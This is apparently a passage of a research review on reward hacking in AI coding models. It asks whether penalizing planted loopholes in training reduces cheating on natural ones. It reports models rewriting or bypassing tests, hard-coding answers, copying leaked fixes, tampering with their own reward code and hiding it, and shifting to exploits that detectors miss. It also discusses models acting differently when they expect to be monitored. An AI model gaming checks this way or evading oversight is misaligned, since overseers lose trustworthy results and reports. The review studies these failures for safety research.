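This design comes close to measuring willingness to use natural loopholes, because an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. The researcher still has to infer the model's purpose from its commands. For example, all the inspected models installed packages on a task about a broken build system. This matches one of the patterns for cheating, but Gui considers it ordinary engineering.

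The published results list the kinds of search that each model made on each task across its three runs, so a model that searched in one run looks the same as one that searched in all three. Researchers would need a count for each run to compare a penalized model with another copy.

### Reviewing transcripts

Reviewing transcripts of ordinary work is the most direct way to find natural exploits. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model review 731 benchmark runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model saw the problem and the full transcript but not whether the solution had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the official fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's git history.

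In Gui's sealed environment, the same model made no suspicious searches apart from the package inspection that Gui excuses. The tasks, instructions and tools differed, so the two results do not contradict each other. Opus may readily look up a fix when it has web access but not try to get around a blocked network. A developer who tested a penalized model only in a sealed environment could miss most of the behavior Cursor found.

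Reviewers also disagree about what to count. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), an audit of three open models on two repository benchmarks, counts reproducing a fix memorized in training as an exploit, whereas Gui treats it as honest. The audit's panel of model judges agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time. That agreement is high enough to establish that shortcuts are common, but the judges' errors could hide a small difference between two models.

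Closing a loophole and measuring how far the score falls avoids some of these judgments. NIST describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. This drop measures how much the score depended on access to the site, including any legitimate use, but it doesn't count failed attempts to cheat.

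Developers can also audit training runs, as Xiaomi did, or the work a model does for users. Exploits found there are certainly natural. But user requests rarely come with hidden tests or an official solution, and outside researchers seldom have access to the transcripts.

### Which attempts to count

Khalifa and colleagues calculate the hack rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests. If they included all attempts, a model that failed every visible test would have a hack rate of zero, even if it would have cheated had it known how. The choice of denominator can make a large difference. Gabor and colleagues found that 4.2% of all submissions by Claude Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Among only the submissions that passed the visible tests, 8.7% failed a hidden one.

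Counting only passes causes a different problem when training also improves the model's skill. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 10 pass honestly and 10 pass by cheating. After training, 40 pass honestly and 10 still pass by cheating. The share of passes that involve cheating has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the model cheats as often as before. Counting only passes also leaves out failed cheating, such as Claude Code's attempts to hard-code a few answers in solutions that still failed the visible tests. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the number of attempts, passes and cheats for each model.

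Researchers also have to decide how to count an attempt that both tampers with the tests and solves the problem. *SimHack* counts it as a hack, while Wong and colleagues counted it as correct. An earlier report on their project, *Steering RL Training* (2025), gives a hack rate of 79% for models trained without a penalty, which rises to about 93% if every attempt to overwrite the test function counts as a hack.

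It can also be unclear whether a cheating rate counts tasks or runs. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tool-using tasks that have both an honest solution and a shortcut. Each model received 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, so its rate could be out of 75 runs or 180 tasks. The rates for two DeepSeek models, 0.6% and 13.9%, match 1 and 25 cheats in 180, so Thaman probably counted tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers state the unit, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what is an exploit and the model's access to the tests. It also advises against pooling rates from different kinds of test.

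### Choosing a comparison

Researchers can compare a penalized model with three others: the model before training, an unpenalized copy that earned rewards for the same exploits, and a copy trained on tasks without loopholes. *Steering RL Training* shows what the third comparison adds. Its results give the share of all attempts that exploited an overwritable test function, a loophole that was present in training.

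| Model | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 0% |
| Trained without the loophole | about 0% |
| Trained with the loophole, no penalty | about 79% |
| Trained with the loophole and an exact penalty | about 0% |

The penalty reduced cheating by 79 percentage points compared with the rewarded copy, but made no difference compared with the other two models, because the model hardly ever cheated at the start. The penalty did prevent the model from learning to cheat, which is valuable if the loophole will be in the training tasks anyway.

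A developer who plants loopholes on purpose also needs to compare the penalized model with the copy trained without loopholes. If the penalized model cheats less on natural loopholes than the rewarded copy but more than the copy trained without loopholes, the developer would have done better not to plant any. Comparing the penalized model with the model before training shows whether cheating fell overall, but other effects of the training can change that result. For example, a model that has become better at programming may cheat less because it can solve more tasks without cheating. The copy trained without loopholes controls for this if it has had the same amount of training on otherwise identical tasks.

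To show that a penalty lowers cheating, researchers also need a test on which the model cheats fairly often before training. ImpossibleBench can serve as one for many models. If a model uses a natural loophole only once in a thousand attempts, researchers would need a very large number of attempts to detect a drop.

### Rare cheating and imperfect detectors

Some published rates are already low, such as the 1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of its own tests. The usual approximation for the number of attempts needed from each model is

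n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hack rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. If a penalty lowers cheating from 40% to 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 attempts per model. If it lowers cheating from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700. The rate halves in both cases, but the second fall takes almost 60 times as many attempts to detect.

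The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to be similar. 4,700 attempts at Gui's 20 tasks would therefore provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of 4,700 tasks. Training runs also differ, as the Qwen3-4B experiments showed, so even thousands of attempts from one penalized and one unpenalized model cannot show whether the difference between them would recur in another pair.

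Finding no cheating can also be misleading. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, the probability that it does not cheat in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no cheating in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Thaman found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the same calculation, its true rate could be as high as 1.7% if all 180 tasks were independent, or about 4% if only the 75 runs were.

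These calculations assume perfect labels. A real detector might catch 90% of cheating and wrongly flag 2% of honest attempts. If the true hack rate is 1%, the detector flags 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9% of attempts. If a penalty halves the true rate to 0.5%, the detector flags about 2.4%. The measured rate therefore falls by only about 15%, and most of the flagged attempts are honest in both cases. Detecting this smaller fall would take about 21,000 attempts per model.

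A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them, but only if they are the same for the models trained with and without the penalty. Suppose the penalty leaves the cheating rate at 1% but changes the model's coding style, so that the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of honest attempts instead of 2%. The measured cheating rate then falls from 2.9% to 2.4%, as it would if cheating had halved.

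Researchers therefore need to check large samples of each model's runs by hand, including runs that the detector did not flag. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed cheating. Finding no cheating in 50 unflagged runs is still compatible with cheating in almost 6% of all unflagged runs, several times the 0.6% that Thaman reported for DeepSeek-V3.

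## Three views of what the penalty teaches

Suppose a developer has penalized a model for rewriting `test.py`, and the model then works in a real repository whose git history contains the fix it needs. It may leave the history alone because it has learned not to cheat. It may copy the fix because training only taught it to stay away from `test.py`. Or it may copy the fix only when detection seems unlikely. Each view has supporters, though most of them were writing about cheating in general rather than planted loopholes.

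### A general disposition not to cheat

Anthropic comes closest to treating the general disposition as a training goal. In its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, it describes training tasks "designed to teach appropriate boundaries", including the blocked tasks that reward the model only for stopping. Anthropic hopes models will apply the lesson beyond the particular blocker. It has some reason to, because it tentatively credits changes in its training tasks with reducing a related fault that it was not tracking closely at the time, explaining away inconvenient evidence.

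This view assumes that a model already has a concept of cheating before any penalty, learned from training text about rigged tests and exam fraud. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026), gave what he called a "very handwavy explanation" of why rewarding cheating makes models worse in other ways. He suggested that a model that generalizes well tends to store shared features once, because that is more efficient, so it may have broad representations of good and bad that are entangled with cheating. By extension, if a penalty acts on the same representations, it could also reduce kinds of cheating that no detector covers.

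On this account, planting many kinds of loophole should help. Reinforcement learning adjusts whatever inside the model made a penalized attempt more likely. Part of that may be specific, such as a tendency to edit test files, and part may be a general readiness to pass by unintended means. If a developer plants 20 kinds of loophole, each specific tendency is adjusted by the penalties for its own kind, while the general readiness is adjusted by the penalties for all 20. With a single planted loophole, the same penalties adjust both parts, so there is less reason to expect the general part to change much.

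*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* gives a similar account in terms of character. A helpful, harmless and honest assistant would not cheat on a test, so rewarding a model for cheating moves it toward a different character. Rewarding it for reporting a flaw in the test should strengthen the honest one.

Some evidence suggests that models have a concept of cheating and that training can make them act on it more or less. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's tendency to cheat could raise or lower its cheating, although the documents never demonstrated any. However, these documents discuss cheating openly, whereas a penalty only lowers an attempt's score, so the training algorithm has to pick out what the penalized attempts had in common.

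The penalty may teach a concept of cheating that differs from the one the developer meant. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argues that cheating is just behavior that earns reward, not a natural category, and that it lies on a continuum along which smarter models generalize more easily. People disagree about whether reproducing a memorized fix is cheating, which gives the argument some support. A model could have a real concept of cheating that covers tampering with tests but not reading old commits. Its restraint would then generalize, but it would still copy a fix leaked in an old commit.

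### Whether restraint spreads as readily as cheating

The most hopeful argument that the penalty teaches a general disposition is that if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to write insecure code and found that it also began giving immoral answers to unrelated questions. Some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news, because they had feared that training on particular examples would create only "tiny islands of alignment" in an otherwise unaffected model.

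On this view, restraint in coding could spread from planted loopholes to natural ones, because exploiting spread from a number puzzle to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues add that reinforcement learning also spreads good behavior, but their example is reasoning, which is a skill rather than a form of restraint.

Penalizing cheating probably doesn't generalize as broadly as rewarding it. A dishonest assistant would rewrite the tests and an honest one would not, so rewarding that favors dishonesty quite specifically. But an honest assistant, a cautious one and one that never noticed the loophole would all leave the tests alone, so a penalty for rewriting them favors all three equally.

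A model also needs only one loophole to cheat. Suppose a task has five loopholes and a model uses each with an independent probability of 20%. It will cheat in 67% of attempts. If a penalty halves each probability to 10%, it will still cheat in 41%. General restraint therefore has to be strong to make much difference in a task with many loopholes.

Later training can then reverse what the penalty taught. A model that exploits a natural loophole no detector covers still gets the full reward, and it gets nothing extra for leaving the loophole alone. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that even a careful developer can easily build a task that the model can pass only by cheating. On such a task, the model always gets less reward if it doesn't cheat. Good character may not be enough to prevent this either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that had gone through character training still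 learned to cheat when later training rewarded it.

Attempts to undo learned misconduct come closest to testing the symmetry, and their results are not very encouraging. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which safety training restored good behavior in chat but not in programming. If that training consisted mostly of conversations, a penalty in coding tasks might do better on code, but the experiment would then be another example of restraint not spreading beyond the setting where it was trained.

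In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later found that differences in response length largely explained this effect. After they corrected for length, further training could still move the models back and forth repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behavior. If restraint and cheating both spread easily, a batch of undetected exploits late in training could undo what the penalty achieved.

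Cheating learned in training does not spread to every setting, and restraint learned there might not either. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for cheating on flawed training tasks. The model then attacked outside systems in simulations but appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may see beating the grader as serving a good cause, because it helps the model pass its training. The blog compares this to writing insecure code for a cybersecurity class, which does not make a model worse in general. If that is right, cheating on a graded task reveals little about a model's character, and penalizing it would not teach the model much about character either.

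The symmetry argument makes it plausible that restraint spreads to some degree, but gives no reason to expect it to spread as far as cheating does or to last as long.

### Avoiding only what was penalized

The argument for narrow avoidance is that the penalty cannot favor a model that never cheats over one that avoids only the planted loopholes. If every planted loophole is a folder called `admin/` that contains the answers, neither model opens it, so both get the same reward on all of these tasks. Avoiding the folder is also easier, because the model only has to recognize its name, whereas to avoid all cheating it must work out what the developer intended in each new task. Planting more kinds of loophole gives the model more to recognize, but a large model could easily learn to recognize all 26 kinds in EleutherAI's collection.

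A penalty acts only on exploits that the model attempts during training. MIT Technology Review points out that reasoning models can invent new approaches as they work, so they could cheat in ways that training never rewarded. No detector would have checked for those exploits during training. There can be many of them, since the hack agent in *MiMo-V2.6* found many exploits that the team had not seen in training. After repeated repairs, however, the agent could find no more.

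Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the magazine that fighting this behavior is like playing whack-a-mole, and that developers have no way to make a model care about what they care about. The comparison fits narrow avoidance, since hitting one mole does nothing to the others. But Ladish also said that developers drive the behavior "down deeper and deeper" while smarter models get better at hiding it. Unlike switching to another exploit, hiding implies that the model's behavior depends on what an overseer can see, which is closer to the idea that models learn the odds of getting caught.

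Ryan Greenblatt is more cautious about what better incentives would achieve. His April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws mostly on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and describes models that oversold their work, skipped difficult parts and cheated on very hard tasks. He expects poor incentives in reinforcement learning to be the main cause, especially where work is hard to check. But he is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives on their current training tasks. Some tasks may be structured in a way that rewards the appearance of success, and the resulting behavior could carry over into real use.

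He also thinks that much of the behavior comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than from one coherent goal. If so, a penalty could remove one bad habit and leave the rest. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check. A penalty for planted exploits has the same weakness, because it depends on the developer being able to verify what happened.

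However, Greenblatt only partly supports the narrow view. He calls the underlying tendency "relatively general", which is the kind of tendency a general disposition would have to replace. The strictest version of narrow avoidance, in which training changes only the exact behavior it rewards or penalizes, also cannot explain why learned cheating spreads.

Training on a narrow set of cases may improve behavior only in similar cases. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on close copies of a misconduct test improved behavior on that test but not on a broader assessment, while teaching the reasons for good behavior carried over further. Those experiments used example responses, not penalties, but a penalty on its own resembles the less successful method because it gives the model no reasons.

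A reward can also spread a habit that only looks like the intended one. Anthropic, as quoted in Mowshowitz's post, found that in an early training run, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A model penalized for cheating might similarly learn only to make its work look clean.

### Learning the odds of getting caught

In a September 2026 post, Mowshowitz argues that developers cannot solve the problem just by repairing their training tasks. Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its tasks for faults that ranged from exploitable graders to broken setups. Mowshowitz thinks developers could greatly reduce such faults but would never eliminate them, and that other problems would remain even if they did.

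The argument for deterrence comes from a commenter replying to Mowshowitz below the post. The commenter contends that developers need not eliminate every loophole if models conclude that cheating is not worth attempting in any given task. Developers must therefore catch and punish most attempts, and models must not be able to recognize a group of tasks on which cheating reliably benefits them. The commenter would have monitors investigate, run sting operations on tasks that models had exploited before, and adapt over time. A model might then pass up even an unmonitored loophole, because it could not distinguish it from a monitored one. The commenter compares this approach to ordinary policing.

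A simple calculation shows when cheating stops paying. Let an undetected cheat earn 1 and a detected one earn −*f*, and let *q* be the probability of detection. If the model solves the task honestly with probability *s* and earns 1 for doing so, cheating has the lower expected reward when

*q* > (1 − *s*) / (1 + *f*)

For a task that the model can solve 20% of the time, developers must catch more than 80% of cheating if a detected cheat earns zero. If it earns −1, they must catch more than 40%, and if it earns −3, more than 20%. Severe penalties therefore allow weaker detection but make every false alarm more damaging.

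However, the average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose developers monitor 90% of the loopholes. If the model cannot tell which ones, *q* is 0.9 everywhere. As long as the model can solve more than 10% of the tasks honestly, cheating then yields less reward on average than honest attempts, even if a detected cheat gets zero reward rather than a negative one. If the model can recognize the unmonitored loopholes, *q* is zero there, and cheating yields more reward whenever the exploit is more likely to succeed than an honest attempt. Another commenter made this objection, warning that models may learn through reinforcement which tasks are safe to exploit.

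Penalizing planted exploits is especially prone to teaching a model when cheating is safe. Developers can detect nearly every use of a flaw they built, but they have no detector for many natural flaws. If a model can tell the two apart, the penalty would not deter it from exploiting the natural ones, which is what developers most want to prevent.

Developers can make planted and unplanted loopholes harder to tell apart. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* favors a method that can occasionally turn any of a large set of secure tasks into an insecure version, so that the task itself gives no clue that it is a trap. It also suggests making some of the traps particularly difficult, so that cheating is tempting. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggests copying, token for token, the situations in which models previously misbehaved, and rewarding models for behaving well in them. The commenter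 concedes that this would not determine what a model does when it is certain that nobody will catch it, but hopes that competent overseers could prevent such certainty.

The argument does not require a model to calculate expected rewards, since reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern by strengthening exploits where they tend to succeed and weakening them elsewhere. The model must still generalize. If it was penalized for rewriting tests, it must come to treat a leaked git history as something a monitor might also cover. It therefore needs some broad concept of cheating, as it would to acquire a general disposition, but it associates that concept with a risk rather than a value.

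If the penalty teaches the model to associate cheating with risk, a low rate of cheating during training may not last. Another commenter notes that a model that never cheats in training could be robustly honest or could cheat only when the incentives favor it, and that real use offers many such incentives. Greenblatt adds that companies choose training methods by how well the resulting models behave in use. This favors models that still game their training but do not show it afterward. This selection could produce a model that responds to oversight even if no individual penalty taught it to.

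### What each view predicts

The table compares a penalized model with an unpenalized copy that trained on the same tasks.

| What the penalty teaches | Natural loophole in a graded task | No grader apparent | Model told that cheating will go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general disposition | Less cheating, even when the exploit is unfamiliar | Less cheating, if the copy cheats there at all | The reduction remains |
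| Narrow avoidance | Less cheating only if the exploit resembles a penalized one | Same pattern as in a graded task | No particular change |
| The odds of being caught | Less cheating if a monitor seems likely | Uncertain, with less risk but also less to gain | The reduction shrinks or disappears, if the model believes it |

Tests without an apparent grader are the hardest to interpret. If the unpenalized copy also stops cheating in these tests, the penalty has nothing left to reduce, and all three views predict the same result. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argues in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that this is common. Nostalgebraist thinks everyday use mostly brings out fixed habits from training, not the flexible pursuit of reward that appears in graded tasks. A commenter replied that models regularly cheat in mundane coding work too. Nostalgebraist agreed that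 this was plausible and said the behavior depends on context.

It can also be unclear whether a task has an apparent grader. A user's repository, for example, may contain a test suite but no mention of a score. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, distinguishes automated graders, which a model can exploit, from looser judgments, which it can only influence through flattery or subtle manipulation. According to Astral Codex Ten's interpretation, he thinks models correctly treat people as the looser kind, so their misbehavior toward users is subtler. A developer who looked only for rewritten tests in a user's repository could mistake this subtler misbehavior for restraint.

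Telling the model that cheating will go unnoticed separates the views more clearly. Under Nostalgebraist's distinction, a reflex of avoiding `test.py` should persist whatever the model believes about monitoring, whereas flexible pursuit of reward should change with that belief. But the model may treat the statement as a trap, especially after training with sting operations, and continue to behave well. It may also take the statement as a hint that shortcuts are acceptable, which could increase cheating even in a model that had never learned to expect detection. Giving the same statement to the unpenalized copy helps control for the effect of the hint. If cheating rises by 10 percentage points in the copy and by 30 in the penalized model, the extra 20 points are evidence that part of the penalty's effect depended on expected detection.

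A single model could also fit more than one view. It might avoid test files by habit but leave git history alone only when someone seems to be watching. To settle the disagreement, researchers therefore have to answer two questions for each kind of exploit. The first is whether the penalty reduces cheating on exploits that were absent from training. Narrow avoidance predicts that it will not, unless those exploits closely resemble the penalized ones. If cheating does fall, the second question is whether the cause is a learned value, a resemblance to penalized exploits, or the expectation of getting caught.

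## Whether cheating falls on exploits absent from training: controlled experiments

Only a few experiments have penalized a model for one kind of exploit and then measured another, and their results conflict. In the most direct test, penalizing a model for tampering with files also made it hard-code fewer answers, although it had no opportunity to do so during training. Another group then used the same puzzle with a detector that caught only some of the tampering. The model switched to tampering that the detector missed, and on one benchmark it hard-coded about as many answers as an unpenalized copy.

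### New problems with the same loophole

The easiest test of transfer keeps the same loophole and changes only the problems. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could overwrite the test function and earned the same rewards as in the Qwen3-4B experiments.

Without a penalty, both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. This mostly failed because their solutions could not pass the tests they wrote. After about ten steps they switched to solving the problems honestly, which seldom worked either. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. On new problems where they could still overwrite the tests, the trained Phi model cheated 99.9% of the time and the Llama model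 78.9%.

Wu and Tang then penalized attempts according to the model's internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differed only in whether the speaker meant to take a shortcut, and found the direction in the activations that separated the two kinds. They reduced the reward of any attempt that scored above its group's average in this direction. In the most effective version, they multiplied the reward by 1 − α*s*, where *s* rises from 0.5 for an attempt just above the average to nearly 1 for one far above it.

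The Phi model cheated 84.0% of the time when the penalty strength, α, was 1 and 24.9% when it was 2. A successful cheat normally earns 3.5. At α = 1, a flagged cheat still earns up to 1.75, usually more than the 0.5 earned by an honest attempt that compiles but fails. At α = 2, a flagged cheat earns zero or less. The drop in cheating fits the earlier calculation that a penalty works reliably only when a cheat earns less than an honest failure.

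At the same strength, the Llama model's rate fell to 15.1%. The rates for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, fell from 79.0% and 75.2% to 18.1% and 16.0%. Wu and Tang also trained copies of Phi and Llama that could not overwrite the tests and so had no chance to learn the exploit. When given access afterward, these copies cheated only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time. The penalized Phi and Llama models still cheated eight to ten times as often as these copies.

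Imperfect detection may explain much of the remaining cheating. Because the penalty compares each attempt with the rest of its group, a cheating attempt can keep its full reward if the others look even more like shortcuts. Wong and colleagues, who had exact labels, reduced cheating through the same kind of loophole to nearly 0%.

### From editing files to hard-coding answers

Khalifa and colleagues tested for a different exploit from the one they had penalized. During training on the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost reward if it passed by editing the test or changing the problem. They then gave the model HumanEval and LeetCode problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden, and looked for solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to pass them.

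For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the largest number smaller than *n* that divides *n* evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the unpenalized model wrote a function that returned 1 for every input. The number puzzle doesn't allow this kind of exploit, because each puzzle is a single case with no hidden tests.

The penalty reduced hard-coding on both benchmarks, and larger penalties reduced it more. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% with no penalty to 15% on HumanEval, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. This is the best evidence that penalizing one coding exploit can reduce another.

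The penalized model still cheated five times as often on HumanEval as it had before training, when 3% of its passing solutions cheated. The penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase seen in the unpenalized copy (23 of 35 percentage points). Some of the remaining increase may come from the worked examples, which had already raised the rate before reinforcement learning began.

Labeling errors probably do not explain the fall. The language model that judged cheating matched human labels on 86% of the unpenalized model's HumanEval solutions (kappa 0.63), and on 90% of LeetCode solutions (kappa 0.80). Errors of this size could distort a rate of 3%, but they could hardly produce a fall of 23 points unless the judge's error rates differed greatly between the two models.

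More seriously, the rate counts only passing solutions, so some of the fall may reflect better problem-solving. In a later experiment on the same puzzle, unpenalized models solved 44.6% of HumanEval problems and penalized models solved 70.7% (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*).

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the unpenalized model has 62 honest passes and 38 cheats, a rate of 38%. If honest passes rise in the same proportion as in the later experiment, to about 98, and the number of cheats stays the same, the rate falls to 28%. To reach 15%, the number of cheats must also fall to about 17. Ward and colleagues used a different model, so the figures are only illustrative, but better problem-solving alone probably cannot explain the whole effect.

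### A detector that misses some exploits

Khalifa and colleagues could detect every way of cheating on the puzzle, but Ward and colleagues deliberately used a weaker detector. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same worked examples and distinguished three main exploits:

- replacing the check with one that always passes
- deleting the part of the check that requires each number to appear exactly once
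- changing the numbers or the target

The detector flagged every use of the first exploit but never flagged the other two. Before reinforcement learning, the model used the three exploits in 2.0%, 1.6% and 0.8% of attempts.

Without a penalty, the model learned to replace the check in most attempts. With the penalty, it never replaced the check, but in about 26% of attempts it deleted the rule about using each number once. Deleting the rule still earned full reward, so training reinforced it. Ward and colleagues tested the penalty with three random seeds and got similar results at every size they tried.

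A developer who relied on this detector would have seen no cheating. Ward and colleagues simulated how a developer would choose a model by ranking their baseline models only on the reward from the flawed check and the rate of detected cheating. The top-ranked model was a penalized model that cheated on 28% of attempts. Similarly, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer file in Roth and colleagues' text games, but it exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of runs.

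Ward and colleagues also tested their models on HumanEval and LeetCode, where the models could edit the tests or hard-code answers. The table gives the share of attempts that used each exploit. "Other edits" combines three smaller categories, such as deleting tests.

| Benchmark and exploit | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: test that always passes (penalized) | 0.5% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
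| HumanEval: hard-coding | 0.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| HumanEval: other edits to the tests | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| LeetCode: test that always passes (penalized) | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| LeetCode: hard-coding | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| LeetCode: other edits to the tests | 2.7% | 12.5% | 10.1% |

The penalty reduced the penalized exploit on new problems but had little effect on the other exploits. Total cheating fell from about 29% to 7% on HumanEval and from about 63% to 39% on LeetCode, but these totals alone make the transfer look broader than it was. The penalized exploit accounts for the whole fall on HumanEval, where the other exploits became slightly more common, and for about four fifths of the fall on LeetCode.

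Hard-coding on LeetCode is the closest match to the test by Khalifa and colleagues, and the penalty made almost no difference to it. However, the penalized rate of 28.8% has a standard error of 10.3 points across three seeds, which is too imprecise to rule out a moderate reduction or increase.

The most likely reason the two experiments disagree is that their detectors differed in which exploits they covered. Khalifa and colleagues penalized every exploit that the puzzle allowed. In the later experiment, the model could still earn full reward by deleting a rule, so it kept practicing cheating throughout training, and what it learned may have carried over to LeetCode. If so, a penalty reduces untrained exploits mainly by preventing the model from learning to cheat, and it fails when the model can learn to cheat from an unpenalized exploit.

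The experiments also used different measures and different generations of Qwen models. Khalifa and colleagues counted passing solutions, while Ward and colleagues counted all attempts. In the original Countdown-Code experiments, training without a penalty raised Qwen3-8B's rate on HumanEval to only 17%, less than half the rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. EleutherAI, which had great difficulty teaching Qwen 3 models to cheat through reinforcement learning, speculates that their readiness to cheat changes slowly in training. If so, it may also be slow to fall.

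The rule deletion was not strictly absent from training, because the model encountered it there and earned reward for it. But a developer who plants loopholes in real repository tasks is in a similar position, because the same tasks may contain natural loopholes that no detector covers. The risk depends on how many of these remain. Every puzzle in Countdown-Code had an undetected loophole, whereas the hack agent in *MiMo-V2.6* eventually found none that it could exploit in the cleaned tasks.

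Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one task, the model answers questions such as what color a banana is. It earns a reward of 1 for the right answer and, on questions about color, another 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". A detector penalizes all of these words except "indeed", so adding "indeed" to a right answer raises the reward to 1.1, while adding "actually" lowers it. The model trained with this penalty consistently said "indeed".

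These toy results cannot show how often penalties fail, because Ward and colleagues adjusted the tasks until a penalty left the undetected version of the cheating in place. They did this to create a setting for testing an alternative to penalties. In a variant where half of the training examples came from prompts with no loophole, penalties still failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six tasks.

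Their alternative, gradient routing, performed much better on the number puzzle with the same incomplete detector. It confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a set of added parameters, which the developer removes after training. The final model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, partly because it kept using the detected exploit during training and never learned the undetected ones. An incomplete detector can therefore be enough to prevent undetected cheating, but penalizing the attempts it flags may be a poor way to use it.

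### Between flattery and code

Two other experiments tested transfer between coding and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a model that learned to cheat in increasingly serious ways over a series of tasks. In the first task, it earned reward for echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of its own training code, which it had never had during training.

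The model changed the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of those. A model that had not been through the earlier tasks never changed the code to increase its reward in 100,000 trials. Anthropic then retrained the first model not to flatter users. After retraining, it tampered with its reward substantially less, but still significantly more often than the model that had never learned to cheat.

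Retraining against sycophancy reduced tampering more than general training to be helpful, honest and harmless, which did not significantly change the rate. This suggests that correcting a specific kind of cheating can reduce a more serious kind that training never included. But the researchers had told the model that it was in training, given it a private space for planning, and produced the tampering by rewarding a series of related misconduct. Retraining against sycophancy, the first behavior in the series, may have worked only because the tampering developed from it. A natural loophole in a coding task may have no such connection to the exploits that a developer penalizes.

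Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report reductions in both directions. Their reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. First, a model called the Hacker searches for answers that score well without being good, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. They then train another model, reducing its reward whenever the Auditor flags a likely exploit.

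Without an Auditor, the model gamed 61.3% of coding tasks by hard-coding outputs or manipulating the tests. With an Auditor trained only on sycophancy, it gamed 48.2%. An Auditor trained on code gaming lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%. Auditors trained on the matching behavior lowered the rates further, to 19.6% for code gaming and 38.4% for sycophancy.

Before reinforcement learning, the model gamed 4.2% of coding tasks and gave sycophantic answers 36.2% of the time. Relative to these starting rates, the Auditor from the other domain prevented about a quarter of the increase in code gaming and half of the increase in sycophancy.

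However, the detector probably transferred here, rather than the model's restraint. Beigi and colleagues describe the result as an Auditor from one domain suppressing exploits in another. If the sycophancy Auditor supervised training on code, it penalized coding exploits directly, though less accurately. This Auditor scored 0.58 at recognizing coding exploits, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

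Another of their results supports this interpretation. A Hacker they trained to exploit only sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding tasks. A model trained only on sycophancy, and penalized for it, should have gamed code less often than that. The reported rate of 48.2% is much higher, which makes sense if the model had also been rewarded for gaming code. Cheating spread between the domains, since training a Hacker on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, and training one on code raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. This experiment did not test whether restraint spreads the same way.

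### Training on tasks without loopholes

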